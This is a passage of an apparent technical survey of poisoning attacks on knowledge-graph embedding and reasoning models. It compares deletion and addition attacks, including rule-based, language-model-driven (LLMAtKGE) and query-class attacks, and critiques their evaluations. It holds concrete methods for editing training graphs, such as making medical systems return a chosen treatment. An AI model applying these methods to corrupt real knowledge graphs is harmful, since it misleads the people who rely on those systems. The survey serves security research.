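| WN18RR, TransE | 0.82 | 0.54 | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.65 | 0.62 | – | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.62 | 0.57 | – | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.71 | 0.62 | – | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

On WN18RR, deleting one training fact per target pushed most predictions of the three multiplicative models out of first place. For DistMult, only 16 per cent of the answers stayed first, and the rest had an average reciprocal rank of about 0.11, roughly equivalent to ninth place. TransE was the only model on which the new measures did not beat the direct deletion method of 2019.

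Influence functions take far longer to compute than the similarity measures but give almost equal results. To choose deletions for 100 targets on DistMult with WN18RR, the attacker needs 0.07 seconds with cosine similarity, 7 to 9 seconds with gradient similarity and 79 minutes with influence functions. Instance similarity failed only for ConvE on WN18RR. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the measure suits shallow models, whereas ConvE passes the vectors through further layers before it computes a score.

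CRIAGE has no entry for ConvE because the matrix it has to invert was singular. Its formula also assumes a particular training loss. When Bhardwaj and colleagues retrained DistMult on WN18RR with that loss, CRIAGE lowered the MRR to 0.67, while cosine similarity lowered it to 0.12.

The attacks had much less effect on FB15k-237, probably because, as in the 2019 experiment, its entities have more facts. The drop from 1.00 also exaggerates the damage. When Bhardwaj and colleagues deleted 100 random facts from the whole graph, or 0.04 per cent of it, DistMult's MRR on the targets still fell to 0.68. So few random deletions are very unlikely to have caused that drop. It more likely came from the choice of targets, all of which one training run had ranked first. A second run would probably rank some of them lower even on the unedited graph, but the experiment did not include one as a control.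 The best attribution attacks lowered the MRR on FB15k-237 by only about 0.1 more than random deletions from the whole graph did.

Additions did less harm on both graphs. On WN18RR, the best attribution attack lowered the MRR of the three multiplicative models to between 0.86 and 0.89, while random additions left it at 0.97 to 0.99. On FB15k-237, the best additions lowered MRR by at most 0.04 more than random ones.

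For TransE on WN18RR, no attribution measure beat random additions near the target. Bhardwaj and colleagues explain this by noting that the facts TransE ranks first on this dataset mostly describe hierarchies, such as what is part of what. For 13 of the 15 targets, the most influential fact had the same relation as the target. Deleting that fact breaks a link in the hierarchy, whereas adding a copy of it with one entity replaced creates another link of the same kind. With only 15 targets, this explanation remains a plausible guess.

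### The improvement of "up to 62%"

Bhardwaj and colleagues claim in the abstract of the instance-attribution paper that their attacks improve the degradation in MRR "by up to 62% over the baselines". They never say which results they compare. The number matches the 62-percentage-point difference for deletions on DistMult with WN18RR, where the best attack lowered MRR by 75 per cent and a random deletion near the target lowered it by 13 per cent. But the same subtraction gives 65 points for ConvE, so this reading does not quite fit "up to", which implies that 62 is the largest difference.

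On this reading, the baseline is random deletion, not an earlier attack. CRIAGE lowered DistMult's MRR by 27 per cent, which leaves a gap of 48 points. The largest gap to the best earlier attack is 58 points, for ComplEx. On FB15k-237, the best attribution attack is at most 10 points ahead of random deletion near the target and at most 6 ahead of the best earlier attack. The figure of 62 therefore applies to deletions from a sparse graph and is little guide to the effect of additions or to results on denser graphs.

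### Raising a decoy

In their paper on inference patterns, Bhardwaj and colleagues developed an attack that only adds facts. It promotes a decoy, a rival answer to the same query, instead of weakening the target's support. The attacker picks the decoy and adds facts from which the model will infer it. If the decoy rises past the target, the target's rank gets worse.

In the earlier example, the target is (Sam, allied_with, Joe). For the query (Sam, allied_with, ?), Sam picks the harmless Bob as the decoy entity and wants the model to rank the decoy triple (Sam, allied_with, Bob) above the target. Adding the decoy triple itself would not count in the experiment, because evaluators filter out known triples. Sam therefore adds the reverse, (Bob, allied_with, Sam). A model that treats alliance as symmetric will infer the decoy triple from it.

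In DistMult the inference is automatic because the order of factors doesn't change a product. Let Sam, allied_with and Joe all have the vector (1, 1), and let Bob have (1, 0.5). The target scores 2, while the decoy and its mirror image both score 1.5. Training on the mirror image raises both of their scores by the same amount. Once the decoy's score exceeds 2, Bob ranks above Joe. For the other query, (?, allied_with, Joe), Sam picks a second decoy, such as Ann, and adds (Joe, allied_with, Ann).

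TransE does not treat relations as symmetric in this way, but the same addition can still lower the target's score. If Sam is at (0, 0), allied_with at (1, 0) and Joe at (1, 0), the target has the best possible score of 0. With Bob at (0, 2), the added fact pulls Sam towards Bob + allied_with, which is (1, 2). If Sam moves halfway there and the other vectors stay fixed, the target's score falls to about −1.12.

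The attack can use two other patterns as well:

- **Inversion** needs a relation that runs the other way. To suggest that Sam owns an account, the attacker adds that the account is_owned_by Sam.
- **Composition** needs two facts that together imply the decoy. The attacker adds (Sam, deposits, Account 2) and (Account 2, owned_by, Bob), so that Sam appears to have ties to Bob.

The attacker uses the learned vectors to find suitable relations. In an additive model, for instance, the vectors of two inverse relations should sum to roughly zero, and the vectors of two relations that compose into the target's relation should sum to that relation's vector.

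Bhardwaj and colleagues tried three rules for choosing the decoy entity. One takes the candidate ranked just below the target, because a small push may be enough to lift it past. Another takes the entity whose vector has the greatest cosine distance from that of the target's entity. The remaining rule uses a truth score for the pattern. For symmetry it is

truth = 1 − p(mirror image) · (1 − p(decoy))

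where p is the model's score for a triple, converted to a number between 0 and 1. The attacker chooses the candidate with the lowest value, whose mirror image seems likely but which seems unlikely itself. In DistMult the two probabilities are equal, so the lowest possible value occurs at p = 0.5. The rule then selects the entity about which the model is most undecided.

### The experiment with decoys

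Bhardwaj and colleagues used the same four models and two graphs but a looser rule for targets, taking every test fact that the unedited model ranked tenth or better. This gave 1,195 to 1,369 targets on WN18RR and 3,342 to 5,359 on FB15k-237. Each target had one decoy for its head and one for its tail. The symmetry and inversion attacks added one fact per decoy, or up to two per target, and the composition attacks added two per decoy, or up to four per target. The symmetry attack on TransE with FB15k-237 could therefore add up to 10,718 facts, nearly 4 per cent of the training graph.

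The table gives the MRR on the targets, with the best of the three decoy rules for each pattern.

| | Unedited | Direct addition | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
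| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Symmetry was the strongest pattern throughout. Bhardwaj and colleagues write that their attacks outperform the earlier ones in all cases, but direct addition ties with symmetry to two decimal places on TransE with WN18RR and on ComplEx with FB15k-237.

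A decoy usually pushes its target down by one place. For ConvE on WN18RR, the share of answers ranked first fell from 0.89 to 0.28. If all the displaced answers had dropped to second place, the MRR would have fallen by about 0.305. It fell by 0.31, so nearly all of them must have ended up in second place. The deletions on DistMult pushed their targets much further down.

Inversion had little effect, probably because the creators of both benchmarks had removed inverse relations. On the older WN18, which still has them, inversion was the best attack on ComplEx and lowered its MRR from 0.99 to 0.84. Symmetry remained the best attack on the other three models.

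On TransE with WN18RR, the composition attack raised the targets' MRR from 0.36 to at least 0.53 instead of lowering it. Bhardwaj and colleagues think that TransE is so sensitive to composition that the added facts improve its predictions in general. They confirmed that the decoys had risen too, but they did not test the other facts in the graph. Their explanation also does not cover the symmetry attack with the truth-score rule, which raised the MRR to 0.57 although it adds no composition pattern.

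### Why these attacks need a target

*Adversarial Robustness of Representation Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Bhardwaj, 2022), a doctoral thesis, brings the two attacks together. It defines the attacker's objective as a loss over a chosen set of targets and explicitly contrasts this with damaging overall performance.

The attacker needs a target at every step, both to find candidate facts and to rank them. Candidates for deletion are facts that share an entity with the target, and the attacker compares each one's vector or gradient with the target's. The influence function starts from H⁻¹g(z) for the target, and CRIAGE multiplies the estimated shift by the target's z. A decoy must also compete with a particular answer, so Bob is useful only because he competes with Joe for the same query.

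A fact's influence also varies from one target to another. In the earlier example, the target's vector was (2, 1), so an attacker using cosine similarity chose to delete the fact with the vector (1, 0.5). If the target's vector were (1, −0.5), that fact's cosine would be 0.6 and the other fact's would be 1, so the attacker would delete the other fact. An attacker without a target could invent targets, and Zhao and colleagues later reused attacks of this kind in a setting where the test facts are unknown.

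One of the CRIAGE experiments measures overall accuracy. Pezeshkpour and colleagues targeted all 5,000 facts in each test set and added one false fact for each. DistMult's MRR over the whole test set fell from 0.938 to 0.838 on WN18 and from 0.458 to 0.372 on YAGO3-10, while random additions lowered it by less than 0.02 on either graph. The result looks like that of an untargeted attack, but the attacker had to know every test fact in advance.

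## Attacking chosen facts without access to the model

The attacks by Zhang, Pezeshkpour, Bhardwaj and their colleagues all let the attacker read the victim model's vectors. A targeted attacker does not need them, because the facts that support a prediction are in the training graph, and anyone who can edit a public graph can usually read it too. RATA, a 2021 attack by Banerjee and colleagues, replaces the vectors with a reinforcement-learning agent that chooses edits by observing how the target fact's score changes. Later attacks do not need the score either.

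### Deleting the fact behind a rule

*Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2022) uses logical rules in place of the model. It assumes that a KGE model learns the regularities of its graph and that short rules can express them. If so, a fact that lets a strong rule derive the target should also affect the model's prediction of the target.

A program called AnyBURL learns the rules from the training graph. It gives each rule a confidence, which is the share of the rule's predictions that are correct. Three of the learned rules show what they look like:

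- People have the nationality of the country where their birthplace lies (confidence 0.76). The rule derives (Sawashiro, nationality, Japan) from (Sawashiro, born, Tokyo) and (Tokyo, located, Japan).
- Cheese contains whatever nutrients milk contains (0.86).
- If one word is a related form of another, the reverse also holds (0.92). The rule derives (breakable, relatedForm, break) from (break, relatedForm, breakable).

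For each target, the attacker finds all the rules that derive it from facts in the graph, takes the one with the highest confidence, and deletes the fact that rule relied on. If the rule relied on two facts, the attacker deletes one at random. This choice can affect other predictions. Deleting Sawashiro's birthplace affects mainly Sawashiro, while deleting (Tokyo, located, Japan) removes support for the nationality of everyone born in Tokyo.

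To add a fact, the attacker copies the explaining fact and replaces one entity with a random one that the graph never uses in that position. The new fact is deliberately senseless and might, for example, give Sawashiro's birthplace as Carbohydrate. Learning the rules takes 100 seconds per graph, and each attack then takes about 0.05 seconds.

### A fault in the earlier measurements

Betz and colleagues built their experiments on the public code of Bhardwaj and colleagues. They found that its 2021 evaluation protocol exaggerates the damage from an attack because, after the attack, it no longer filters deleted facts or non-target test facts out of the rankings.

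Suppose a model ranks Avatar above Titanic for (James Cameron, direct, ?). With Avatar filtered out, Titanic has rank 1. If Avatar's triple is a test fact outside the target set, the protocol puts Avatar back into the list after the attack. Titanic then falls to rank 2, and its reciprocal rank drops from 1 to 0.5, even if the model has not changed.

In one demonstration, this change of filter lowered the MRR on the targets from 1.00 to 0.76 without any attack or retraining. With the attack, the MRR was 0.62, so the filter change accounted for nearly two thirds of the drop.

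The revised protocol uses the original filter, extended only to cover added facts. Betz and colleagues also averaged five runs, because the results varied considerably, and retrained each model on the unedited graph as a control. They attacked 100 targets per run with one edit each. The table gives the MRR on the targets. The white-box columns show the best result among direct edits, instance similarity and gradient similarity.

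| | Retrained, no edits | Random deletion | Best white-box deletion | Rule-based deletion | Best white-box addition | Rule-based addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.992 | 0.916 | 0.237 | 0.244 | 0.890 | 0.876 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.981 | 0.890 | 0.272 | 0.278 | 0.887 | 0.874 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.174 | 0.175 | 0.927 | 0.878 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.865 | 0.869 | 0.817 | 0.822 | 0.828 | 0.843 |
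| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.853 | 0.873 | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.845 | 0.856 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.821 | 0.818 | 0.777 | 0.775 | 0.779 | 0.799 |

The rules did nearly the same damage as the best white-box deletions, although the white-box columns show the best of several attacks for each model. On WN18RR, the rules also produced the most harmful additions. Their weakest result was for additions against ConvE on FB15k-237, where random additions did slightly more harm (MRR 0.788).

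In the control, retraining alone lowers the MRR on FB15k-237 to between 0.82 and 0.87, and the best deletions lower it by only another 0.04 to 0.05. The much larger drop that Bhardwaj and colleagues saw in 2021 after 100 random deletions therefore probably came from the filter and the new training run. The effects on WN18RR remain large under the revised protocol.

The rules help explain why the graphs differ. In WN18RR, many targets link a word to a related form, and the training graph contains the same link in reverse. Deleting the reverse link removes most of the evidence, so an attacker could probably get much of this effect without learning any rules. In FB15k-237, other facts usually support the same conclusion. Besides Sawashiro's birthplace, the graph records that she lives in Tokyo and is a Japanese voice actor, and rules can derive her nationality from either fact.

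The attacker needs no access to the model, but the experimenter uses it to choose target facts that it ranks first. A real attacker who cannot query the model would not know whether it predicts a target, and might waste edits on a fact that the model already ranks low.

### Choosing a fact by its wording

A rule learner uses only the structure of the graph, but the names of entities and relations also carry information. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this information in *Exploiting Pre-Trained Language Models for Black-Box Attack against Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, with a language model already trained on large amounts of text.

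In the attack that Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLMAtKGE*, the candidates are the facts that share an entity with the target. The language model turns the target and each candidate into vectors, and random walks add information about the surrounding graph. The attacker then selects the candidate most similar to the target. This is close to the instance similarity of Bhardwaj and colleagues, except that the vectors come from a language model the attacker controls rather than from the victim model.

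The method depends on meaningful text. Freebase, for instance, identifies the degree "Doctor of Medicine" as /m/027f2w, which is useless to a language model without the label. Similar wording is also an imperfect sign of support. Li and colleagues give an example from another method that combines language models with graphs, in which the vector for "20th United States Congress" is closer to the vector for "21st United States Congress" than to those for the 20th Congress's members. The members may well be more useful for predicting facts about that Congress.

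### Asking a language model to choose and explain

LLMAtKGE, published by Li and colleagues in October 2025, has a language model choose the edit by reasoning in words. A popular entity may have too many neighbouring facts to fit in a prompt. Long lists also make the model switch repeatedly between options until it exceeds its output limit. In one transcript, it writes "I'm really confused now" after going back and forth between two candidates.

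The attacker therefore filters the candidates first. For a deletion, the attacker uses an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to convert the target and its neighbouring facts into vectors, then keeps the few facts with the highest cosine similarity to the target. Li and colleagues tried lists of 3 to 10 facts on WN18RR and 5 to 30 on FB15k-237.

To base this filter on more than wording, they fine-tune the model to classify triples as true or false, also giving it vectors that summarise each entity's surroundings several steps out. The vectors are initialised from a TransE model, which an attacker could train on the public graph. On a machine with five GPUs, fine-tuning takes about three hours for WN18RR and eight for FB15k-237, compared with 100 seconds for rule learning.

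A second language model, Qwen3-8B, then receives a multiple-choice question. The prompt tells it to act as an expert in attacks on knowledge graphs and asks which numbered fact to delete so that a KGE model can no longer predict the target. The prompt may also include a worked example and descriptions of the entities. Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning and returns the number of the fact it chose.

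For the target (feverish, derivationally related form, pyrexia), the model selected (pyrexia, derivationally related form, feverish) for deletion. Its stated reason was that the two facts reinforce each other, which the symmetry rule of Betz and colleagues also expresses.

To add a fact, the attacker again starts from the influential fact and replaces one of its entities. The candidates are entities two or three steps away from the target's entities. The attacker ranks them by three measures of centrality in the graph, combines the top entries from each ranking, and has the language model pick one. In the same example, the language model replaced "pyrexia" with "unfitness", producing (unfitness, derivationally related form, feverish). The explanation it generated was that "unfitness" is related to being unwell but has a different adjective, "unfit", and should therefore mislead the victim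 model.

Such explanations are easy to read but not always reliable. In the feverish example, the model also assessed (pyrexia, hypernym, symptom), which means that pyrexia is a kind of symptom. It misinterpreted the direction of the relation and flagged the fact as possibly wrong. The worked example in the printed prompt is also inconsistent, since its reasoning supports option 1 but its answer field contains 3. Li and colleagues give individual examples of the explanations but do not measure how often they are correct. They also claim that earlier methods offer no human-readable explanations, but the rules of Betz and colleagues are readable too. A person can understand a rule such as "born in Tokyo, so Japanese" and check its confidence against the graph.

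### How the language-model attack compares

Li and colleagues made one edit per target and used only targets that all four victim models ranked first. The table gives the MRR on these targets, with deletion results before the slash and addition results after it. Direct edits and influence functions are white-box attacks, and the last three columns show black-box attacks.

| | Random | Direct | Influence function | Betz and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | LLMAtKGE |
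|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.88 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 0.97 | 0.30 / 0.88 | 0.29 / 0.86 | 0.29 / 0.94 | 0.21 / 0.92 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.87 / 0.97 | 0.85 / 0.94 | 0.29 / 0.88 | 0.31 / 0.82 | 0.31 / 0.93 | 0.21 / 0.91 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.71 / 0.99 | 0.86 / 0.97 | 0.22 / 0.88 | 0.20 / 0.90 | 0.14 / 0.87 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.63 / 0.83 | 0.59 / 0.86 | 0.54 / 0.81 | 0.67 / 0.84 | 0.66 / 0.81 |
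| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.62 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.57 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.67 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.69 | 0.61 / 0.70 | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.68 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.62 / 0.66 | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.63 | 0.59 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.53 / 0.61 |
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.63 / 0.75 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.64 / 0.65 |

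On WN18RR, LLMAtKGE's deletions were the most effective against all three multiplicative models, ahead of both white-box methods. Its advantage is less consistent elsewhere. It beat the attack of Yang and colleagues in 12 of the 16 comparisons, but it produced the lowest MRR of any black-box attack in only eight and tied for the lowest in a ninth. For additions to DistMult and ComplEx on WN18RR, the rules did more harm and take much less computation. For DistMult on FB15k-237, LLMAtKGE's deletions were barely better than random ones.

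Some of the reported lead also depends on choosing the prompt that suits the victim model, which a black-box attacker, who knows nothing about that model, could not do. Li and colleagues tested several versions of the deletion prompt on WN18RR. Their main results for the three multiplicative models match those from the prompt with a worked example and no entity descriptions, while their result for TransE matches the one from the prompt with both. If the attacker had used the version without descriptions for every model, TransE's MRR would have been 0.73, the same as after random deletion.

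The white-box comparison is also incomplete, because it leaves out gradient similarity, one of the strongest methods in the 2021 experiments. Influence functions did no better than random deletion against ConvE on WN18RR, although Bhardwaj and colleagues had used them to lower the MRR to 0.22. On FB15k-237, the random deletion results are close to those under the old protocol and well below those Betz and colleagues obtained with the fixed filter. This suggests that the comparison still used the old filter, in which case the drops from 1.00 overstate the damage there too.

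These weaknesses affect the ranking of the attacks more than the finding that attacks can succeed without access to the model. On WN18RR, three black-box methods, based respectively on rules, text similarity and a reasoning language model, each removed most of the multiplicative models' correct predictions with one deletion per target.

### Why the comparison leaves out an untargeted attack

Li and colleagues did not compare their method with the untargeted attack of Zhao and colleagues because, they say, its code is not public and its setting is incompatible with their experiment. The incompatibility follows from the attacker's goal, since an untargeted attack has no target facts on which to compare the two. An experimenter could still score the same facts after both attacks, but the untargeted attack's much larger budget would make the result hard to interpret.

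Both untargeted and targeted attacks can work without access to the model. Li and colleagues list the untargeted attack of Zhao and colleagues as a black-box method, alongside Betz's and Yang's targeted attacks. Like Betz and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues learn rules from the graph, but they use them to damage predictions in general.

### Promoting false facts while leaving the rest alone

The black-box attacks described so far lower the rank of true facts. *MaSS* (You, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) instead tries to make a model predict false facts chosen by the attacker. The attack adds paths of facts that support the false fact, much as Bhardwaj and colleagues used the composition pattern to raise the rank of decoys. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, success without access to the model depends on how plausible the facts along the path are. The search therefore looks for paths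 that make semantic sense and leave the model's normal behaviour intact. The attack was tested on six KGE models.

A targeted attack that is stealthy in this sense should also leave other predictions unchanged, whereas an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy needs them to change.

### Attacking a class of queries

Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, work under the same condition but attack a wider target, systems that answer questions with several parts. An example is how to mitigate the malware that targets the software package BusyBox and launches denial-of-service attacks. These systems compute a vector for the whole question and return the entities with the most similar vectors.

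The attacker chooses a pattern, such as "how to mitigate malware that targets BusyBox", and every query containing that pattern becomes a target. The attacker may want these queries to return one chosen answer or any wrong answer.

The attack, called ROAR, needs neither the complete graph nor the victim's parameters. The attacker has a surrogate graph with 50 to 70 per cent of the real graph's facts and trains a surrogate model on it. By default, this model uses the same type of embedding as the victim but a different architecture. To plant a chosen answer, the attacker samples queries from the surrogate graph and looks for new vectors, for the entities named in the pattern and their neighbours, that minimise

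mean distance from target queries to the chosen answer + λ · mean distance from other queries to their correct answers

where λ sets the weight of leaving other queries undisturbed. The attacker then searches for facts to add that fit the new vectors, using only relations that already occur between entities of those categories. The direct attack of 2019 proceeds in the same order.

The table shows Hits@5 on the target queries when the attacker only adds facts. The two pairs of columns describe separate attacks. The first four rows come from systems for cybersecurity and medicine.

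| Query asks for | Chosen answer, before | Chosen answer, after | Correct answer, before | Correct answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerability | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Mitigation | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Treatment | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Freebase entity | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| WordNet entity | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

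On queries without the pattern, MRR and Hits@5 fell by at most 0.05. Xi and colleagues also tried influencing the queries themselves by planting misleading evidence that users then include in their questions. Combined with the added facts, this raised Hits@5 for the chosen treatment from 0.86 to 0.97.

The attack depends on a good surrogate. When the surrogate used a completely different type of embedding, added facts raised Hits@5 for the chosen vulnerability by 0.14 instead of 0.50, and for the chosen treatment by 0.50 instead of 0.76. The attack also became much weaker when the surrogate graph contained too few of the real facts. A defender can remove facts that fit their surroundings badly, but removing the worst-fitting 30 per cent lowered the system's Hits@5 on ordinary vulnerability queries from 1.00 to 0.72.

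Xi, Pang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, called an attack "targeted" if it forces a chosen answer and "untargeted" if it forces any wrong answer, as image researchers do. The 2023 version of this work uses "backdoor" for the first and "targeted" for the second. In both versions, the second kind of attack aims at a limited class of queries and tries to leave other queries unaffected.

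Attacks on a class of queries fall between targeted and untargeted attacks as defined for KGE models. The attacker decides in advance where the damage should occur, as in a targeted attack, but does not know which queries users will ask. The attacker therefore has to optimise on sample queries and hope the effect carries over, as in an untargeted attack. An attack on a class of one query is simply a targeted attack. When the class includes every query, no other queries remain to protect, so the second term of the objective disappears and forcing wrong answers becomes an untargeted attack.

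## The rule-based attack on overall accuracy, 2024

In an attack published at the information-retrieval conference SIGIR in 2024, Zhao and colleagues use logical rules to decide which training facts matter to a model's overall accuracy. They delete facts that follow from the strongest rules, or add facts that follow from rules they have made false.

### The case against targeted attacks

Zhao and colleagues object to targeted attacks for two reasons. First, attackers rarely know in advance which facts a system will have to judge. Second, the results are more informative about one model than about the graph. An attack computed from TransE's vectors may exploit a peculiarity of TransE and fail against other models, and comparing vectors does not explain why an edit works. They want an attack that shows which of a graph's regularities KGE models depend on, so that developers can build more robust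 models.

The attack by Betz and colleagues targets specific facts but uses no model, so the objection about models concerns the attacker's access, not the attacker's goal. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and criticise the attack only for adding senseless facts.

The definition of the new task also mixes the attacker's goal with the attacker's access. Zhao and colleagues describe an attacker in their introduction who can see neither the test facts nor the KGE model, but in their formal problem statement they use "untargeted" to mean only that the test facts are hidden.

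### Learning the rules

The attacker learns the rules with NCRL, a program that *Neural Compositional Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Cheng, Ahmed and Sun, 2023) introduced to predict missing facts. The body of each rule is a chain of relations, and the head is the single relation that the chain implies. For example, the son of someone's mother's mother is that person's uncle.

NCRL takes random walks through the graph and records the relations along each path, and any relation that directly links its ends. It then trains a neural network to predict the direct relation from the path. For a long path, the network picks two neighbouring relations that seem to belong together, replaces them with a weighted blend of existing relations, and repeats this until one relation remains. In the example, hasMother followed by hasMother becomes hasGrandma, and hasGrandma followed by hasSon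 becomes hasUncle.

In NCRL, a rule's confidence is the network's estimate of the probability that the head can replace the body. Anyone can check the confidence values of Betz and colleagues by counting correct predictions, but NCRL's values depend on what the network has learned.

Zhao and colleagues use only rules whose bodies have two relations, so NCRL does not need to break the bodies into smaller steps. Cheng and colleagues report training times for NCRL of 77 seconds on WN18RR and 410 seconds on FB15k-237. The attacker must also match the rules against the whole graph. Memariani and colleagues, in their paper on confidence scores, warn that the complete procedure can become a bottleneck on large graphs.

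### Deleting the conclusions of strong rules

For each relation, the attacker takes the 50 rules with the highest confidence that have this relation as their head. Every training triple x then receives an influence score:

F(x) = pool of f(x, ρ) over all selected rules ρ

Here f(x, ρ) is the confidence of rule ρ if the rule derives x from other facts in the graph, and 0 otherwise. "Pool" is an operation such as the mean or the maximum. The attacker deletes the triples with the highest F until the budget runs out.

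Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with the rule

bornIn(X, Z) ∧ locatedIn(Z, Y) → bornIn(X, Y)

Under this rule, a person born in one place was also born in any larger place that contains it. Suppose the rule has a confidence of 0.8 and the graph contains (Zoe Saldana, bornIn, New Jersey), (New Jersey, locatedIn, USA) and (Zoe Saldana, bornIn, USA). The rule derives the third triple from the other two, so the third scores 0.8 for this rule and the other two score 0. The attacker therefore deletes (Zoe Saldana, bornIn, USA).

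Zhao and colleagues delete the conclusion of a rule and leave its premises in the graph, whereas Betz and colleagues would delete one of the premises. A model that has learned the rule could easily restore a single deleted fact, but the attack works by removing the examples from which a model would learn the rule. After enough deletions, the graph still records many people as born in American states but few as born in the USA. Training may use the deleted triples as negative samples, which would teach the model that the rule is wrong. The damage should then extend to people whose facts the attacker never touched.

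The choice between mean and maximum affects which triples the attack deletes. Suppose one triple follows from a single rule with confidence 0.9, while another follows from three rules with confidence 0.5 each. The first scores higher by the maximum, but the second scores higher by the mean over all selected rules, because its confidences add up to 1.5, compared with 0.9 for the first. Zhao and colleagues do not state which they used in the experiments.

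The limit of 50 rules is also much less selective on WN18RR than on FB15k-237. WN18RR has 11 relations, which allow only 121 different bodies of two relations, or 484 if the rules can also follow relations backwards. FB15k-237 has 237 relations, which allow at least 56,169 bodies. For a given head, the 50 "strongest" rules are therefore at least a tenth of all possible rules on WN18RR and less than a thousandth on FB15k-237.

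### Adding the conclusions of false rules

For additions, the attacker starts from the ten lowest-confidence rules for each relation and makes them worse by replacing one relation in the body. A random replacement often produces a rule that cannot apply to anything. If hasJob replaces locatedIn in the example, the body becomes bornIn(X, Z) ∧ hasJob(Z, Y), which requires Z to be both a place and a person.

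To avoid this, the attacker chooses the relation that shares the most entities with the one it replaces:

cor(r → r′) = (number of entities attached to both r and r′) / (number of entities attached to r)

Suppose that 100 entities are attached to bornIn, of which 60 are also attached to studyIn and 20 to hasJob. The correlations are 0.6 and 0.2, so the attacker replaces bornIn with studyIn:

studyIn(X, Z) ∧ locatedIn(Z, Y) → bornIn(X, Y)

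This false rule derives (James Cameron, bornIn, USA) because James Cameron studied in California, but he was born in Canada. The attacker collects every triple that the false rules derive, then samples from them to fit the budget, keeping relations in roughly their usual proportions.

The correlation fails to exclude some impossible rules because it ignores whether an entity is the subject or object of a relation. If 80 of the 100 entities had a recorded job, the attacker would replace bornIn with hasJob. The rule's body would then be hasJob(X, Z) ∧ locatedIn(Z, Y), which requires Z to be both a job and a place.

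A false rule can also lead to true conclusions, since many people who studied in the United States were born there. Zhao and colleagues do not mention checking for this, and the attacker could not fully check without seeing the test facts. Some of the additions may therefore give the model correct facts that were missing from the graph.

### Deletions compared with random deletions

Zhao and colleagues attacked seven models on FB15k-237 and WN18RR, with budgets of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 per cent of the training triples. TransE, DistMult and ComplEx learn from individual facts. R-GCN and CompGCN use graph neural networks, which compute an entity's vector partly from the vectors of its neighbours. RNNLogic and NCRL predict missing facts from learned rules, though Zhao and colleagues count them as KGE methods too. The attacker also uses NCRL to make the attack, so when NCRL is the target, the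 attacker is not really ignorant of the model.

The table shows the results of deleting 10 per cent of the training triples, with MRR before the slash and Hits@10 after it, both as percentages.

| | Unedited | Random deletion | Rule-based deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, TransE | 29.36 / 48.20 | 26.81 / 45.44 | 26.72 / 44.76 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 25.42 / 40.40 | 23.49 / 38.53 | 23.06 / 37.45 |
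| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 27.04 / 43.04 | 25.07 / 41.01 | 24.90 / 40.15 |
| FB15k-237, R-GCN | 27.73 / 42.68 | 24.74 / 40.38 | 25.21 / 39.65 |
| FB15k-237, CompGCN | 35.15 / 53.30 | 30.42 / 49.42 | 31.73 / 49.22 |
| FB15k-237, RNNLogic | 33.08 / 48.52 | 29.23 / 45.31 | 25.01 / 38.09 |
| FB15k-237, NCRL | 40.68 / 54.12 | 42.16 / 53.99 | 34.29 / 48.43 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 20.20 / 49.90 | 18.33 / 45.20 | 17.89 / 42.39 |
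| WN18RR, DistMult | 39.31 / 52.94 | 35.50 / 48.28 | 33.44 / 44.94 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 44.86 / 55.82 | 40.06 / 51.16 | 38.67 / 47.42 |
| WN18RR, R-GCN | 37.45 / 42.49 | 32.90 / 38.88 | 30.36 / 35.53 |
| WN18RR, CompGCN | 46.39 / 53.80 | 40.48 / 48.42 | 37.62 / 44.31 |
| WN18RR, RNNLogic | 46.44 / 52.49 | 40.25 / 46.62 | 32.88 / 36.34 |
| WN18RR, NCRL | 23.45 / 60.91 | 26.72 / 63.08 | 24.03 / 61.07 |

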